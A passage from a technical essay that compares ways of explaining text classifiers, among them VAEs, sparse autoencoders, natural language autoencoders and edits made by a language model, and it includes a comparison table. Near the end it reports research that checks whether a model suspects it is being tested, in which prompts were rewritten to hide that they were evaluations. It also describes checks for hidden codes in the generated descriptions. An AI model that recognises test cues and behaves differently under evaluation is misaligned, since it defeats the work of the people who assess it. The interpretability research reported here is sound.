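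A few true details could also account for most of the FVE. Even the implausible summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. When the researchers trained on only the final paragraph of each plausible summary, which covers the end of the text, the FVE still reached 0.67.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This barely affected reconstruction, so the information probably isn't in the exact choice of words. These checks wouldn't detect the gardening code, however, because a paraphrase of "a book about gardening" is still about gardening.

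The same reasoning applies to a VAE. XPROA's neighbourhoods depended on accurate reconstruction, which shows that the latent vector contains enough information to recover the text. But accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a latent dimension represents what someone thinks it does, or that the classifier relies on that dimension.

### Having a language model edit the text

An instruction such as "make the opinion of the service positive and change nothing else" specifies the concept in advance, and following it produces a text that a person can compare with the original. XPROB also edits text without a neural generator, but it inserts the input's words into other texts and can't follow an instruction about a concept.

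The table compares these methods with a VAE.

| Method | Labels needed | Name of the changed feature | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | none for a basic VAE | none, until someone interprets the dimension | read the decoded text and compare it with the reconstruction |
| Counterfactual representation | the concept's value for each training text | the label | compare with predictions on edited texts |
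| Sparse autoencoder | none to find the features | a description added later | test the description on new texts, then change the feature and rerun the classifier |
| Natural language autoencoder | none, but training starts from written summaries | the description, which may be false | compare its claims with the input, then edit it |
| Language-model edit | none | the instruction | compare the two texts |

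An edit by a language model has no reconstruction gap, because the classifier's prediction on the original text is available directly. But the rewriting itself may affect the prediction. A suitable baseline is a second rewrite in which the language model is instructed to leave the concept unchanged. If both rewrites change the label, the cause is probably the language model's style. It also helps to limit which words may change, as Mihaila and colleagues do.

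CEBaB would be good for comparing such edits with changes in a latent space. A language model could make the same changes as the human editors, and the classifier's response to each version would show which method came closest to the human edits. The matched reviews should be included too, since they take little work to find and were already hard to beat at estimating average effects.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language-model edits to check whether their method's descriptions could reveal that a model suspected it was being tested. Claude rewrote the prompts from eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests, for instance turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. The results support the method as a whole, but the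 edits changed tone, format and wording together, so they can't identify which cue made the model suspicious.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. To test whether the word "vodka" in one prompt was the cause, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions had also referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.
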